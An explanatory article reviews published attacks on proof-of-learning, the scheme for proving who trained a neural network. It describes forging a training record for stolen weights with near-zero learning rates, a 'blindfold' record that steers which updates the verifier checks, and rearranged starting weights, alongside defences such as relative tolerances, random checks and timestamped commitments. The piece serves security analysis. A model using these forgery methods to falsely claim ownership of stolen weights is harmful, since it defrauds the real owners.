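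A verifier who reruns only ten steps encounters less noise and can use a smaller δ. In their later paper, Fang and colleagues describe the setting for CIFAR-100 as k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which lets a checkpoint differ from the verifier's result by a tenth of d_ref. When they reduced both values tenfold, Attack II no longer converged. They attribute this to small constants that software adds when computing the loss to avoid numerical errors. Because of these constants, even a perfect prediction leaves a small gradient that no change to the images can remove.

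Jia and colleagues had recommended saving one checkpoint per epoch, which for CIFAR-10 means k = 390. Zhang and colleagues instead chose k = 100, because a verifier with a single update per epoch has no choice of which one to check. The attack also worked against settings much like the defaults in the software that Jia and colleagues released, although a stricter verifier could have stopped it on at least one dataset.

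Fang and colleagues reran Attack II on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a baseline for their own attack, with a tolerance of δ = 0.008. They report that its errors were much smaller than δ at every step on both datasets. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the attack fails on CIFAR-100 at a smaller tolerance, unless the checkpoint interval explains the difference.

The blog post also questioned the honest errors that Zhang and colleagues plotted, which were about ten times smaller than those in the original paper. Fang and colleagues could explain the difference only if the prover and verifier had used the same machine. But underestimating the honest error doesn't obviously favour the forger, because Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its errors were below the honest ones, and a smaller honest error makes that harder. The forged error also comes mostly from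 the distance between checkpoints, which is the same on any machine.

Fang and colleagues also argued that an owner can defeat the attack by publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself. That changes the original threat model, in which the forger has the dataset. Hashing may not be enough, since the experiment with two halves of CIFAR-10 shows that the forger can use similar pictures from elsewhere. The blog post criticized Zhang and colleagues for not supplying their code, but they later published it, and Fang and colleagues ran it for their own comparison.

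### Forging with a near-zero learning rate

Fang and colleagues then found a much simpler way to keep the weights almost unchanged. Every training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a learning rate close to zero gives an update close to zero on any data. In their *infinitesimal update attack*, the forger places checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, as in Attack II, and records a learning rate so small that k steps can't move the weights by δ. The forger can fill in everything else at random, including the data.

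This removes most of the obstacles to Attack II. The forger doesn't need the owner's dataset, doesn't have to alter any pictures and can't fail to converge. Hashing the data doesn't prevent the forgery, because the forger can list any pictures, including real ones, and hash them before submitting the record. Keeping δ secret doesn't help much, since the forger can always choose shorter hops and a lower learning rate.

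The verifier can see the learning rate, because the record has to state it, but the scheme doesn't establish which rates are legitimate. The rate also doesn't have to be absurdly small. Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary CIFAR-10 gradients with a length of about 7.8. Ten steps of plain gradient descent with such gradients move the weights by at most 78η, so any η below about 0.007 keeps the drift under 0.57, which is 0.008 of d_ref for ResNet-20. Many honest developers reduce the learning rate below that towards the end of a run. Gradients at the forged checkpoints may be longer, but the forger can lower the rate to compensate.

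Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, five times each, against a verifier who checked every update. They set δ at 0.008 of d_ref, which is eight times the error that Jia and colleagues had measured for a single step of honest training on ResNet-20 and four times the error for ResNet-50. Every forged update passed with an error far below δ. On CIFAR-100, the errors were less than a tenth of those from Attack II.

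A still smaller δ would not stop the forgery, because any δ small enough to catch the forged hops would also reject the honest owner. For ResNet-20, a forged record as long as the honest one covers the distance d_ref in 7,800 hops, each 0.00013 of d_ref, or about an eighth of the honest error on a single step. The forger could make the hops even smaller by adding checkpoints. Fang and colleagues add that a verifier can't solve the problem by looking for checkpoints on a straight line, because a forger can use any path with short enough hops.

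### What the forgeries cost

Researchers agree that the infinitesimal update attack takes far less computation than training, but they disagree about whether Attack II saves any, because they count the computation for the second derivative differently. The forger needs this derivative to find out how each pixel affects the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues compare the work of forging and training by counting gradient computations. An honest step takes one, while a forged step takes one for the update and three for each round of adjusting the pictures, or 31 in total for ten rounds. Training took 78,000 steps, so forging takes less computation than training if the record has fewer than 78,000 / 31, or about 2,516, steps. If the attack needs 20 rounds, as the caption suggests, a forged step takes 61 gradient computations and the limit falls to about 1,279 steps.

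Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes. A forward pass runs a batch through the network once to get its answers, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about twice as much computation, so an honest step is equivalent to three forward passes. They timed the code released by Zhang and colleagues and found that the second derivative took more than 20 times as long as the gradient, which they convert to 40 forward passes. One round of adjustment then takes 43, and a forged step with ten rounds takes 431, including one forward pass for placing the weights on the line. Honest training takes 78,000 steps, or 234,000 forward passes, so Attack II saves computation only if the record has fewer than about 543 steps.

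The tolerance determines how many steps the forger needs. Suppose δ is 0.008 of d_ref and the starting point lies about d_ref from the stolen weights. The forger has to divide the line between them into at least 1 / 0.008 = 125 hops. With a checkpoint every ten steps, that makes 1,250 steps, and slightly more in practice to leave room for drift.

| Method | Gradient computations, as Zhang and colleagues count | Forward passes, as Fang and colleagues count |
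|---|---|---|
| Honest training, 78,000 steps | 78,000 | 234,000 |
| Attack II, 1,250 steps, ten rounds | 38,750 | 538,750 |
| Infinitesimal update attack, 125 hops | 0 | 125 |

Attack II takes half as much computation as honest training by the first count, but more than twice as much by the second. The second count is probably closer to the truth for this software, because it includes a measured time for the most compute-intensive operation. But on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that forging records of up to 4,000 steps took less wall-clock time than training. Both counts are rough, and the time needed to compute a second derivative varies with the network and the program.

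The forger's starting weights can also change whether Attack II is worthwhile. If they lie within about 0.43 × d_ref of the stolen weights, 54 hops are enough, so the record needs only 540 steps and the attack is worthwhile by both measures.

Attack III looks much more efficient in theory because it treats the ten batches of an interval as one. At 31 gradient computations per interval, 125 intervals take 3,875, or about 5% of honest training. Fang and colleagues' figure of 431 forward passes per interval gives 53,875, or 23%. However, a gradient over ten batches involves ten times as many pictures as a gradient over one. The saving comes from processing them in parallel, and it shrinks once they no longer fit in the GPU's memory. Zhang and colleagues reached this limit at k = 100 and had to load the batches separately. Their measured savings were much smaller than calculated.

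The infinitesimal update attack needs about one forward pass per hop to compute the next point on the line. A full-length record of 7,800 hops therefore takes about 7,800 forward passes, one thirtieth of the computation that training requires. A record of this length takes up as much storage as an honest one, so a forger who also wants to save storage would submit a shorter record.

### Whether a best tolerance exists

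The verifier should accept nearly all honest updates and as few forged ones as possible. Fang and colleagues analysed these two requirements separately. Because of rounding noise, an honest prover could get many different updates from the same checkpoint. The true acceptance rate is the share of these updates that lie within a ball of radius δ around their average. This share is almost zero when δ is zero and rises continuously towards 100% as δ grows. There must therefore be a smallest δ that reaches any desired rate, such as 99%.

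The second result concerns false acceptance. If forged updates also follow some smooth distribution, the share of them inside the ball rises with δ in the same way, so for any limit on false acceptance below 100%, there is a largest δ that satisfies it. Both results hold for the usual distance measures.

A verifier can meet both requirements only if the smallest δ that accepts enough honest updates is no larger than the largest δ that rejects enough forged ones. For the full-length forgery of ResNet-20, no δ works for a verifier who reruns one step at a time, because δ must be at least about 0.001 of d_ref to accept honest provers but below 0.00013 of d_ref to reject the forger.

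These results prove that each checkpoint has a best tolerance, but they don't give a way to calculate it. The verifier doesn't know the average honest update and usually has just one rerun to compare with the record. The limit on false acceptance also assumes a fixed distribution of forged updates, but a forger who learns the new δ can change the forgery.

If a verifier checks all 7,800 updates and must accept 99% of honest provers, it can wrongly reject only about one honest update in 776,000, assuming the errors are independent. A few trial runs are not enough to measure how large such rare errors are.

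### A tolerance that scales with the update

Fang and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed tolerance with one that depends on the size of the update. The verifier accepts an update only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a constant. They reasoned that honest noise shouldn't often reverse the direction of training, or training wouldn't work. Their proof shows that for any permitted angle between the recorded and recomputed updates, the verifier can choose an α that enforces it. With α = 1, the two updates must lie within 60 degrees of each other, and neither can be twice as long as the other.

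The hops in the full-length forgery of ResNet-20 are about 0.0092 long in ℓ2 distance. Suppose the forger's learning rate is so low that the verifier's rerun moves the weights by only 0.0001. The error is then about 0.0092, which is far below a fixed δ of 0.57 but about 92 times the relative tolerance, which is the length of the shorter update, 0.0001.

The forger could raise the learning rate until the rerun also moves the weights by 0.0092. Unrelated directions among 270,000 weights are almost always close to perpendicular, so the two end points would be about 0.0092 × √2, or 0.013, apart. This is still more than 0.0092, so the verifier rejects the step. Making both updates smaller doesn't help, because the error and the tolerance shrink together. The forger now needs data that move the weights roughly towards the next checkpoint.

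An honest update passes easily if its noise is small compared with its length. A ResNet-20 update of length 0.78 with the honest one-step error of 0.07 uses less than a tenth of the tolerance. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the honest update but also shrinks most of the noise, because the rounding errors in the gradient are multiplied by the same rate.

Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1 on the same two networks as before. The infinitesimal update attack and Attack II both failed because their errors were consistently above the tolerance. To check whether the rule wrongly rejects honest provers with small updates, they trained a model at a learning rate 100 times lower than usual, and it passed in all five runs. This supports the reasoning, but five runs are too few to rule out rare rejections.

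Storing checkpoints at reduced precision could cause such rejections. Fang and colleagues put the overall length of ResNet-20's trained weights at about 55. Saving them as 16-bit numbers, as Jia and colleagues did, shifts them by roughly 0.01 in ℓ2 distance. This rounding error is negligible compared with a fixed tolerance of 0.57, but it could by itself make an honest update shorter than 0.01 fail the relative test. A prover who expects that test would do better to save checkpoints in full precision.

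Choi and colleagues used a similar measure when they extended the method to language models. They divided the reproduction error by the average length of the two updates, so scores range from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Two unrelated updates of equal length score about 1.4, however small they are. A forged hop scores close to 2 when the rerun moves the weights far less than the hop does. A verifier who requires a score well below 1 would reject both. Computing the score still requires rerunning the training steps, so they used it only on a small part of the record.

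Fang and colleagues do not call their rule optimal. The right α depends on the prover's machine and software, just as δ does, and they leave open whether a forger could get past even the best rule. The value α = 1 also leaves considerable room for cheating. Suppose a forger trains honestly for one interval, gets an update of length 1, and then records weights shifted from the result by 0.9 at right angles to that update. The recorded update is about 1.35 long, but the step passes because the error of 0.9 is within the tolerance of 1.

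If all these shifts could point towards the stolen weights, about 80 of them would cover the distance of 71.4 between unrelated ResNet-20 models. With k = 10, the forger would need only 800 honest training steps instead of 78,000. The honest part of each update also moves the weights in other directions, so a complete forgery would take more steps and might fail for other reasons. Fang and colleagues did not test such a record. Lowering α to 0.1 would cut each shift to a tenth of the update, but that is hardly more than the honest noise in the ResNet-20 example above.

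Two years after Fang and colleagues proposed the relative tolerance, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed the vulnerability of schemes based on rerunning training. They divide the serious attacks into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate data. Forged learning rates belong to the first group and altered pictures to the second.

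In Chang and colleagues' own scheme, the verifier uses the recorded checkpoints and training program to search for synthetic data that would produce a similar training path, rather than comparing a rerun with a tolerance. The verifier then trains new models on those data and tests their accuracy on real examples. A genuine path should contain information about the task, so data recovered from it should produce more accurate models than data recovered from a forged path. The researchers report that this distinguished the owner from forgers in their experiments, including against attacks that had beaten earlier schemes. The verifier awards ownership to whichever record yields the most accurate models, so the method depends on the real owner submitting a record for comparison.

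## Forgeries that exploit partial checking

The infinitesimal update attack passes even when the verifier reruns every update. A verifier who reruns only some of them gives forgers another way to pass, because the skipped updates can be false by any amount. In the worked example with ResNet-20, the record has 39 updates per epoch and 7,800 in total, each spanning k = 10 training steps. With Q = 5, the verifier reruns 1,000 of them and accepts the other 6,800 without rerunning them.

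### Why long updates looked suspicious

Jia and colleagues designed top-Q checking to catch joined records, in which the only false update is one long jump from a newly trained model to the stolen one. The new model converges to different weights, so training it a little longer doesn't bring it to the stolen ones. The jump therefore stays long, and checking the longest update in each epoch finds it.

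A forger who covers the same distance in many short updates leaves no long false update, and can also choose which updates will be the longest.

### The blindfold top-Q attack

Fang and colleagues built a record in which the verifier selects only genuine updates. Their *blindfold top-Q* attack works as follows:

1. Draw a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights, and place one checkpoint on it for the beginning of each epoch.
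2. From each of these checkpoints, train genuinely for Q intervals at a high learning rate and save the results.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with evenly spaced checkpoints leading back to the next point on the line. Keep each hop shorter than the genuine updates.

The verifier ranks the updates by length and checks the Q longest, which are the genuine ones, so they all match. A stricter tolerance wouldn't expose the forgery, because these steps are correct and would pass even if the verifier's hardware produced no rounding noise.

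Fang and colleagues tested the attack with Q = 5 on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, using 200 epochs as in the original experiments. When the verifier checked five updates per epoch, it selected the five genuine ones every time. It found false updates only when it checked more than five. The forger in this test knew Q. Elsewhere in the paper, Fang and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the forger knows δ, since the verifier has no reason to reveal its settings. The same objection applies to Q, but a forger who doesn't know Q can prepare for a larger value by training more intervals.

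The attack should work with a normal learning rate. This weakens one of the remedies Jia and colleagues suggested, which was to test the model's accuracy regularly and look for the damage done by huge steps. For ResNet-20, the points on the line are 71.4 / 200, or about 0.36, apart. If each of the five genuine updates has length u, they take the weights at most 5u away from the line. The remaining 34 hops then have to cover at most 5u + 0.36, so each is shorter than a genuine update once u exceeds about 0.012. A single ordinary training step can move the weights by 0.78, which is well above that threshold.

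Fang and colleagues give the average computation per interval, in forward passes, as

3kQ/s + 1

A genuine interval takes k training steps, each equivalent to three forward passes, and placing a checkpoint takes at most one more forward pass. The derivation treats Q/s as the share of updates that are genuine, so s has to be the number of checkpoint intervals per epoch, which is 39. The paper's list of symbols instead defines s as the number of training steps per epoch, which would be 390. With k = 10, Q = 5 and s = 39, the formula gives 3 × 10 × 5 / 39 + 1, or about 4.8 forward passes per interval, compared with 30 for honest training. Using s = 390 would give 1.4, which is too low.

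The forgery takes 37,800 forward passes, about 16% of the 234,000 that honest training needs. Most of these go into 10,000 genuine training steps, which the verifier will rerun. Increasing Q, another suggested remedy, therefore increases the computation needed for both forging and checking. By the worst-case count above, the forger can keep the false hops short enough for any Q up to 19. At Q = 19, the verifier reruns nearly half of the training, and the forger still does only 52% of an honest prover's work.

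### What random checks catch

Random selection takes away the forger's control over which updates the verifier reruns. If a share f of the updates is false and the verifier reruns v of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − f)^v

In the blindfold record, 34 of every 39 updates are false, so a single random check finds a false update with probability 87%. If a verifier makes only three random checks in the entire record, the probability that all three miss is 0.2%. These probabilities depend on the share of updates that are false and hardly at all on the length of the record. If a tenth of the updates are false, 44 random checks find at least one false update with probability 99%, whether the record has a thousand updates or a million.

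Nguyen and colleagues derive the same formula for SciCheck and report that their measurements roughly agreed with it. They tested only small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, although the formula doesn't depend on model size.

A verifier who reruns 1,000 of 7,800 updates at random has only a 12.8% chance of finding a single false one. The table compares three ways to choose the 1,000 updates. The mixed rule takes the longest update in each epoch and four others at random. "Short" means shorter than at least five genuine updates in the same epoch. The figures assume that the verifier rejects every false update it reruns.

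| False updates in the record | Chance of detection, random checks | Top five per epoch | Longest plus four random per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long jump | 12.8% | 100% | 100% |
| One short update | 12.8% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Twenty short updates in different epochs | 94% | 0% | 89% |
| Blindfold record, 34 of 39 in every epoch | Almost 100% | 0% | Almost 100% |

The mixed rule catches both joined records and blindfold records, at the price of a slightly lower chance of finding isolated short updates.

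How much a single false update matters depends on what the record has to prove. In an ownership dispute, a full-length joined record saves the thief no computation, because 7,799 of its 7,800 updates are real training. To save computation, the thief has to submit a shorter record. If the verifier always checks 1,000 random updates, a joined record of 2,000 updates takes about a quarter of the original computation and escapes detection half the time. If the record had fewer than 1,000 updates, the verifier would check them all, including the false one.

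A single false update can hide a large amount of training data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an attacker who records an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but takes many more, on poisoned data. It suggests making a transition more likely to be checked if the weights or the model's performance changed unusually much. Suppose the false update moves the weights 30 times as far as each of the others, and the verifier draws updates in proportion to that distance. A thousand draws would then find it with probability 98%, instead of 12.8%. Unlike top-Q checking, this rule leaves some chance of selecting a small update.

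All these probabilities hold only if the prover fixes the record before learning which updates the verifier will check. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the prover first posts hashes of the weights. The verifier then uses her own secret to randomly select the stages to check, and the prover has to reveal the weights before and after each one. Nguyen and colleagues instead derive the selection from a value that doesn't exist until after the prover commits to the record, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

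Their prover commits to one epoch at a time and deletes the checkpoints that the draw does not select, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They acknowledge that revealing a fixed number of draws this way has a weakness. For example, once the last draw is public, a forger would know that nobody will check the remaining epochs.

Random selection also fails if the test accepts the false updates it selects. If the test rejects a false update with probability r, the forger escapes with probability (1 − fr)^v, which is 1 when r is zero. A forger can make r zero by combining the blindfold attack with the infinitesimal one. If the genuine updates have length 1, the 34 hops back to the line are at most 0.16 long, well within a fixed tolerance of 0.57. If the forger records a near-zero learning rate for those steps, each hop would pass even if the verifier reran it. Random selection therefore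 needs a test such as the relative tolerance to catch these records.

### Why nobody knows which updates to check

Ideally, a verifier could rerun a few updates and know whether all the others were valid. Fang and colleagues call a set of updates *representative* if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the record does. Checking such a set is enough to determine whether the whole record is valid.

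They assume that a representative subset smaller than the whole record exists, but by their definition one always exists when the record has more than one update. If an update is false, that update alone is a representative subset, and if none is false, any subset is representative. The hard part is finding the subset without first rerunning every update.

Fang and colleagues argue that the updates selected for checking would have to be necessary for reaching the final weights, or impossible to obtain unless the earlier updates were correct. Researchers don't know how to identify such updates. A selection rule would at least have to consider how updates relate to one another, whereas top-Q checking selects updates by their individual lengths.

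Jia and colleagues describe training by gradient descent as a Markov process, meaning that the next weights depend on the current weights, data and settings, but not on how training reached the current weights. A verifier can therefore rerun a step from the middle of a record. But a forger can also invent a checkpoint, actually train from it, and get an update that passes every test, so a valid update is no evidence that the checkpoint before it came from real training.

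A forger can also exploit a fixed selection rule by applying it to a draft of the record, seeing which updates it selects, and replacing those with genuine training. The new updates might change the selection, so this won't defeat every rule, but it defeats top-Q checking with 16% of the training computation.

Screening the whole record with statistics doesn't solve the problem either. SciCheck records properties of the gradient at every step, such as its length and the share of positive values, and compares them with those of a run the verifier trained. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of their statistical detectors scored fabricated runs as more unusual than honest ones when the fabricated runs replayed genuine statistics, and that only rerunning randomly chosen segments exposed the forgeries.

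### Choosing a convenient start

The test of the starting weights has a similar gap, because it checks which values occur in a layer but not where they occur. Zhang and colleagues used this to start their forgeries close to the stolen model. They drew the required number of values from the correct distribution, then put the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on.

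Take a layer with only four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Distance from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Random values as drawn | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.66 |
| Same values arranged by rank | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Matching by rank gives the smallest ℓ2 distance possible with these values. The forger has to arrange the values in each layer separately, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares each layer with its own distribution.

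Arranging the starting weights in the same rank order as the stolen weights can bring the two much closer together. If both sets of weights in a layer follow bell curves centred on zero, and the stolen weights' curve is twice as wide, the distance falls to about 45% of what a random order would give. If the curves are equally wide, the arranged start almost coincides with the stolen layer. Real layers don't follow exact bell curves, so these figures are only a guide.

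A verifier could compare the order of the weights in the first and last checkpoints. In the arranged record, every weight keeps its rank within its layer, which honest training is very unlikely to produce. But the forger could swap some of the values, which would make the distance between the two checkpoints slightly longer. The verifier would then need to know how much of the order honest training usually preserves.

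A better solution is for a third party to choose the random seed and for everyone to agree on the generator. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights and compare them one by one, so the prover can't rearrange them. Protocols for auditing training data include such a seed in their commitments. A prescribed seed doesn't stop a forger from drawing a line from the required starting weights to the stolen ones, but the line will be longer and Attack II will take more computation.

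A prescribed seed also rules out the claim of a *lucky initialisation*, in which a thief trains a stolen model a little further and presents the stolen weights as a random starting point. The original scheme relies on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone to detect this.

The rearrangement trick might offer a way around that test. A thief could arrange random values to resemble the stolen model and then train honestly from there. If the rearranged values kept enough of the model's ability, a short run might restore the rest, and the record would contain no false updates and a starting point that passes the test. The thief would end up with a similar model, not an exact copy. It is unknown how well this would work, because Zhang and colleagues used the arranged weights only as the first point of a forged path.

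## Claiming ownership of stolen weights

Tighter tolerances and random checks help a verifier find false updates, but a forged record might not contain any. Suppose a thief who has only a model's final weights draws random starting weights and finds a series of genuine training steps from there to the stolen ones. The record would pass even if the verifier reran every step without rounding noise. This *stochastic forgery* would be worth making if finding the steps took less computation than the original training. Nobody has found such a shortcut or proved that none exists.

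### The cheapness assumption

Proof-of-learning relies on such forgeries costing at least as much as training, which Fang and colleagues call the *cheapness assumption*. They consider the set of all valid records that use the dataset D and end in the weights W_final. Honest training produces some of these records more often than others, and E is their average cost, weighted by how often honest training produces each one. A forger's algorithm F takes D and W_final and returns a valid record. The assumption is that for every possible algorithm,

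average cost of F(D, W_final) ≥ E

An algorithm is *c-cheap* if the average computation it uses is below c × E, where 0 ≤ c < 1 and E is the computation needed for training. With a 0.1-cheap algorithm, a thief could produce a valid record using, on average, less than a tenth of the computation needed for training. The cheapness assumption covers all algorithms, including the one family addressed by Jia and colleagues' argument about running training backwards.

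A thief who knows the final weights can reach them in far fewer training steps than the owner needed. In the one-weight network with the loss (W − 5)², an owner who starts at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 36 steps to get within 0.001 of the minimum. A thief who knows that training ends at 5 can pick a learning rate of 0.5, and one genuine step from 2 lands exactly on 5. A single learning rate can't do this for 270,000 weights at once, but the thief also chooses the starting weights, the data and their order.

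The loss in this example is convex and has a single lowest point, so everyone who trains for long enough ends up with the same weight. A thief could therefore always produce a genuine record for it, at worst by doing the full training. The loss of a deep network is non-convex, with many low points and many routes to each, and researchers don't know whether knowing one of those points makes it easier to find a route there. Fang and colleagues note that a c-cheap algorithm would have to reproduce a model's exact weights, while most known methods for transferring knowledge between networks preserve only the model's behaviour.

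Fang and colleagues prove two lemmas about what a c-cheap algorithm would look like. The first shows that it would usually have to return records that honest training rarely produces. How rarely depends on how much the computation used in honest training varies. If the standard deviation is 5% of the average, and the forger always uses exactly half the average, then honest training produces a record with that little computation at most 1% of the time. They suggest that a verifier might use this to detect forgeries.

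The second lemma considers someone who keeps training honestly, hoping to get a record that takes little computation by luck. With the same figures, a two-in-three chance of success requires at least 110 runs, counting only those that end in the stolen weights.

Neither lemma rules out a c-cheap algorithm. The definition also treats the amount of computation as a property of the record, although two people may do very different amounts of work to produce the same record. If all honest records have 78,000 steps, a verifier can reject anything shorter. But if a forger had a quick way to find a valid record of 78,000 steps, the record wouldn't show that they had used it.

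### Attempts to steer training towards known weights

A thief could not expect to reach the stolen weights by luck. Fang and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their batches. The final weights of two ResNet-20 models were 71.5 apart on average in ℓ2 distance, while the weights had a length of 55.5. For ResNet-50, the figures were 58.1 and 44.6. In both cases, the two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, at about 80 degrees apart. Even the owner could not expect to reach the same weights again, because rounding noise builds up over a full run. A forger therefore has to use the stolen weights to steer the training.

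One way to steer training toward the stolen weights is to choose the order of the training examples. Earlier researchers had used this to rebuild the steps between a known start and a known end of the same run, but a thief doesn't know the owner's start. The update from a batch is the average of the updates from its examples, so Fang and colleagues tested the examples one at a time. They trained a forger's network for one step on a single example and measured whether it had moved closer to the stolen weights. They repeated this for every training example, on both networks and at several stages of training, from a fresh start to 200 epochs. No example brought either network closer at any stage.

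Fang and colleagues conclude that reordering the data is unlikely to work, but a caption calls it impossible, which doesn't follow from their test. Suppose the target lies 10 units straight ahead. One example moves the weights 0.04 forwards and 1 to the left, and another moves them 0.04 forwards and 1 to the right. Either example alone leaves the weights 10.01 units from the target, but in a batch containing both, the sideways movements cancel and the weights end up 9.96 units away. This could matter in practice because, with 270,000 weights, nearly every update is mostly sideways. The objection doesn't apply when steps are very small, since sideways movement then adds almost nothing to the distance. The test also covers only one step, so it can miss a route that leads away from the target before approaching it.

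In a second experiment, the forger invented the examples, aiming for a dataset on which training would end as close as possible to the stolen weights. The program alternated between adjusting the examples to reduce this distance and training the network on them. This steers training toward the stolen weights throughout the run, whereas in Attack I, Zhang and colleagues tried to cover the remaining distance with one altered batch. But reducing the distance often increased the training loss, and vice versa. Fang and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out a better method.

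In another attack, which the original scheme forbids, the forger rigs the optimiser. An existing technique called regularised nonlinear acceleration speeds up training by combining several recent checkpoints into a new one. The forger chooses the combination nearest to the stolen weights and presents its coefficients as ordinary settings. With ten such combinations per epoch, a ResNet-20 model moved steadily towards the stolen weights in all five runs, but it was still far from them after 200 epochs, when the forger had done as much work as an honest owner.

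Based on these results, Fang and colleagues believe that no c-cheap algorithm for deep networks currently exists, but they add that experiments can't rule one out. Their caution is justified because Jia and colleagues had also tried and failed to forge records, and Zhang and colleagues published working forgeries the same year. A failed attempt shows that one method doesn't work on the networks tested, which here were two small image classifiers, but it doesn't show how much computation a better method would need.

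### Proving who had the weights first

An owner can prove priority by committing to the training record and getting the commitment timestamped before anyone else sees the weights. A thief who presents a record ending in the same weights will then have a later timestamp, no matter how little computation the forgery took. Fang and colleagues recommend a timestamped commitment for every submission.

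Fang and colleagues also want the prover to commit to the training data. A forger then has to create the data for every step before submitting the record, instead of only for the steps the verifier selects. Jia and colleagues had favoured publishing the data, but Fang and colleagues consider hashes of it sufficient.

How well timestamps work depends on what the thief does and when the owner registers.

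A copy of an honest published record passes every re-execution, so only the timestamp distinguishes the owner from the thief. The timestamp works as long as the owner registers the record's hash before publishing the record. The owner should also include their identity in the committed data. Otherwise, someone who intercepts the hash on its way to a public ledger could register it first.

An employee might copy the weights on the day training ends and register them that night, before the owner does. The earlier date would then favour the employee's claim. Forging a training record would hardly delay the registration, since the infinitesimal update attack needs no training.

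The owner can prevent this by committing to checkpoints throughout the run, for example once per epoch. A single early commitment wouldn't be enough, because thieves could routinely register random starting weights for popular architectures and later make up checkpoints along a line from those weights to whatever model they stole. A series of dated checkpoints is much harder to fake, because the later ones have to lead towards weights the thief hasn't seen yet. The thief could register checkpoints that barely change until the theft, but a verifier who measured the accuracy of each one would notice that the model had learned nothing until then.

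If the owner never registered the weights, the thief's timestamp is the only one. The owner may still have checkpoint files, but their dates prove little because anyone can change file dates on their own computer. A dated upload to a public model-sharing site would be better evidence, because it would show that the weights existed before the thief registered them. Like any timestamp, though, it would show only which claim came first, not that the earliest claimant trained the model.

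A commitment covers one exact set of weights, so a thief who changes a single number gets a different hash. If the thief has only trained the model a little further (fine-tuning), the verifier can compare the weights directly. Independently trained ResNet-20 models are about 71.5 apart, so two models that are only 2 apart almost certainly share an origin, and the dates show which came first. The original scheme also requires the thief to supply a record for the starting weights, unless the thief passes them off as a lucky initialisation.

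Distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce an existing network's answers, is much harder to detect. A *distillation-based forgery* is a genuine record of such training, with its own random start and timestamp, and its final weights are far from the owner's. Fang and colleagues trained their forger's networks for 200 epochs on labels from the stolen model, but no example moved the resulting weights towards the stolen ones.

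The thief's claim to have trained the new weights is true. The owner objects that the training used the original model's answers, which the thief can list as ordinary labels. A verifier with access to the data might notice that these labels repeat the original model's mistakes, but neither re-execution nor a timestamp would reveal where they came from. Fang and colleagues leave this kind of forgery out of their analysis.

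### Choosing between rival records

Chang and colleagues try to identify the owner from the contents of the records rather than their dates. A verifier, such as a court or patent office, receives several records for the same model and must pick the honest one. Each record contains the checkpoints, the data, the training algorithms and a method for drawing the starting weights. In a valid record, training on the recorded data leads from each checkpoint to the next, apart from hardware noise below a fixed limit.

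A forger succeeds if the verifier approves the forged record instead of the owner's and the forgery takes less running time than honest training on the same machine. An ownership proof is secure if no forger with the powers assumed in the threat model can do both.

The forger is more powerful than in the original scheme, with access to the stolen weights, the training data, the training programs and even the random seed. Chang and colleagues assume only two limits. The first is that any sequence of training algorithms that reaches the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used must use those weights as a target. This is weaker than assuming that no shortcut exists, because it allows shortcuts and leaves the verifier to detect them. The second is that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the training step once, unless the step gives the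 same update for any data.

Chang and colleagues set aside records with missing parts or dishonest starting weights, which existing checks can catch. They classify the remaining forgeries by what the forger falsifies and by whether the checkpoints come from running the recorded steps or were made first.

| | Honest data, manipulated algorithm | False or missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints come from the recorded steps | *Target-seeking loss*: add a penalty for distance from the stolen weights | No example, since it adds risk without saving work |
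| Checkpoints come first | *Near-zero learning rate*: place checkpoints freely and record steps that do almost nothing | *Straight line*: interpolate between start and end; *reversed training*: train the stolen model back towards the start on wrong labels, then reverse the order |

Jia and colleagues dismissed the target-seeking loss because the record would have to disclose it. Chang and colleagues object that provers submit executable programs, and a verifier can't easily tell what those programs do. The verifier could demand a written description of each algorithm, but would then have to reimplement it and reproduce the results. If a prover can hide the loss in a program, re-execution will confirm every step of the forged record.

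Checks that use only the checkpoints have weaknesses too. In 2023, Yunpeng Liu and colleagues published a scheme that tests six statistical properties of the checkpoints and needs no training data. It assumes that the forger has little data and that the owner saves a checkpoint every epoch. Chang and colleagues gave the forger all the data and the owner's random seed, saved a checkpoint every five epochs, and used reversed training to attack a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The honest and forged records scored the same on five properties. The sixth, the longest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in the honest record, but it was 0.021 there and 0.019 in the forgery. Although this was a single comparison, it shows that the six properties don't always identify the owner.

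#### Recovering data from checkpoints

Chang and colleagues base their own test on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In honest training, each update depends on the data, so the checkpoints reveal a good deal about the data. With a near-zero learning rate, the data have almost no effect on the checkpoints. With a target-seeking loss, the effect is somewhere in between, because the penalty pulls the weights in the same direction whatever the data are. Chang and colleagues present a theorem that a stretch of an honest record always has more mutual information with its data than an equally long stretch from a forger who manipulates the algorithm.

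The proof depends heavily on its model of the forger. It requires honest updates to be strictly less predictable than manipulated ones, given the current checkpoint. The paper introduces this property with an informal argument and claims only that honest updates are at least as unpredictable. The strict version is obvious if the forger uses a near-zero learning rate, but the difference could be very small if the forger uses a loss that pulls the weights only weakly toward a target.

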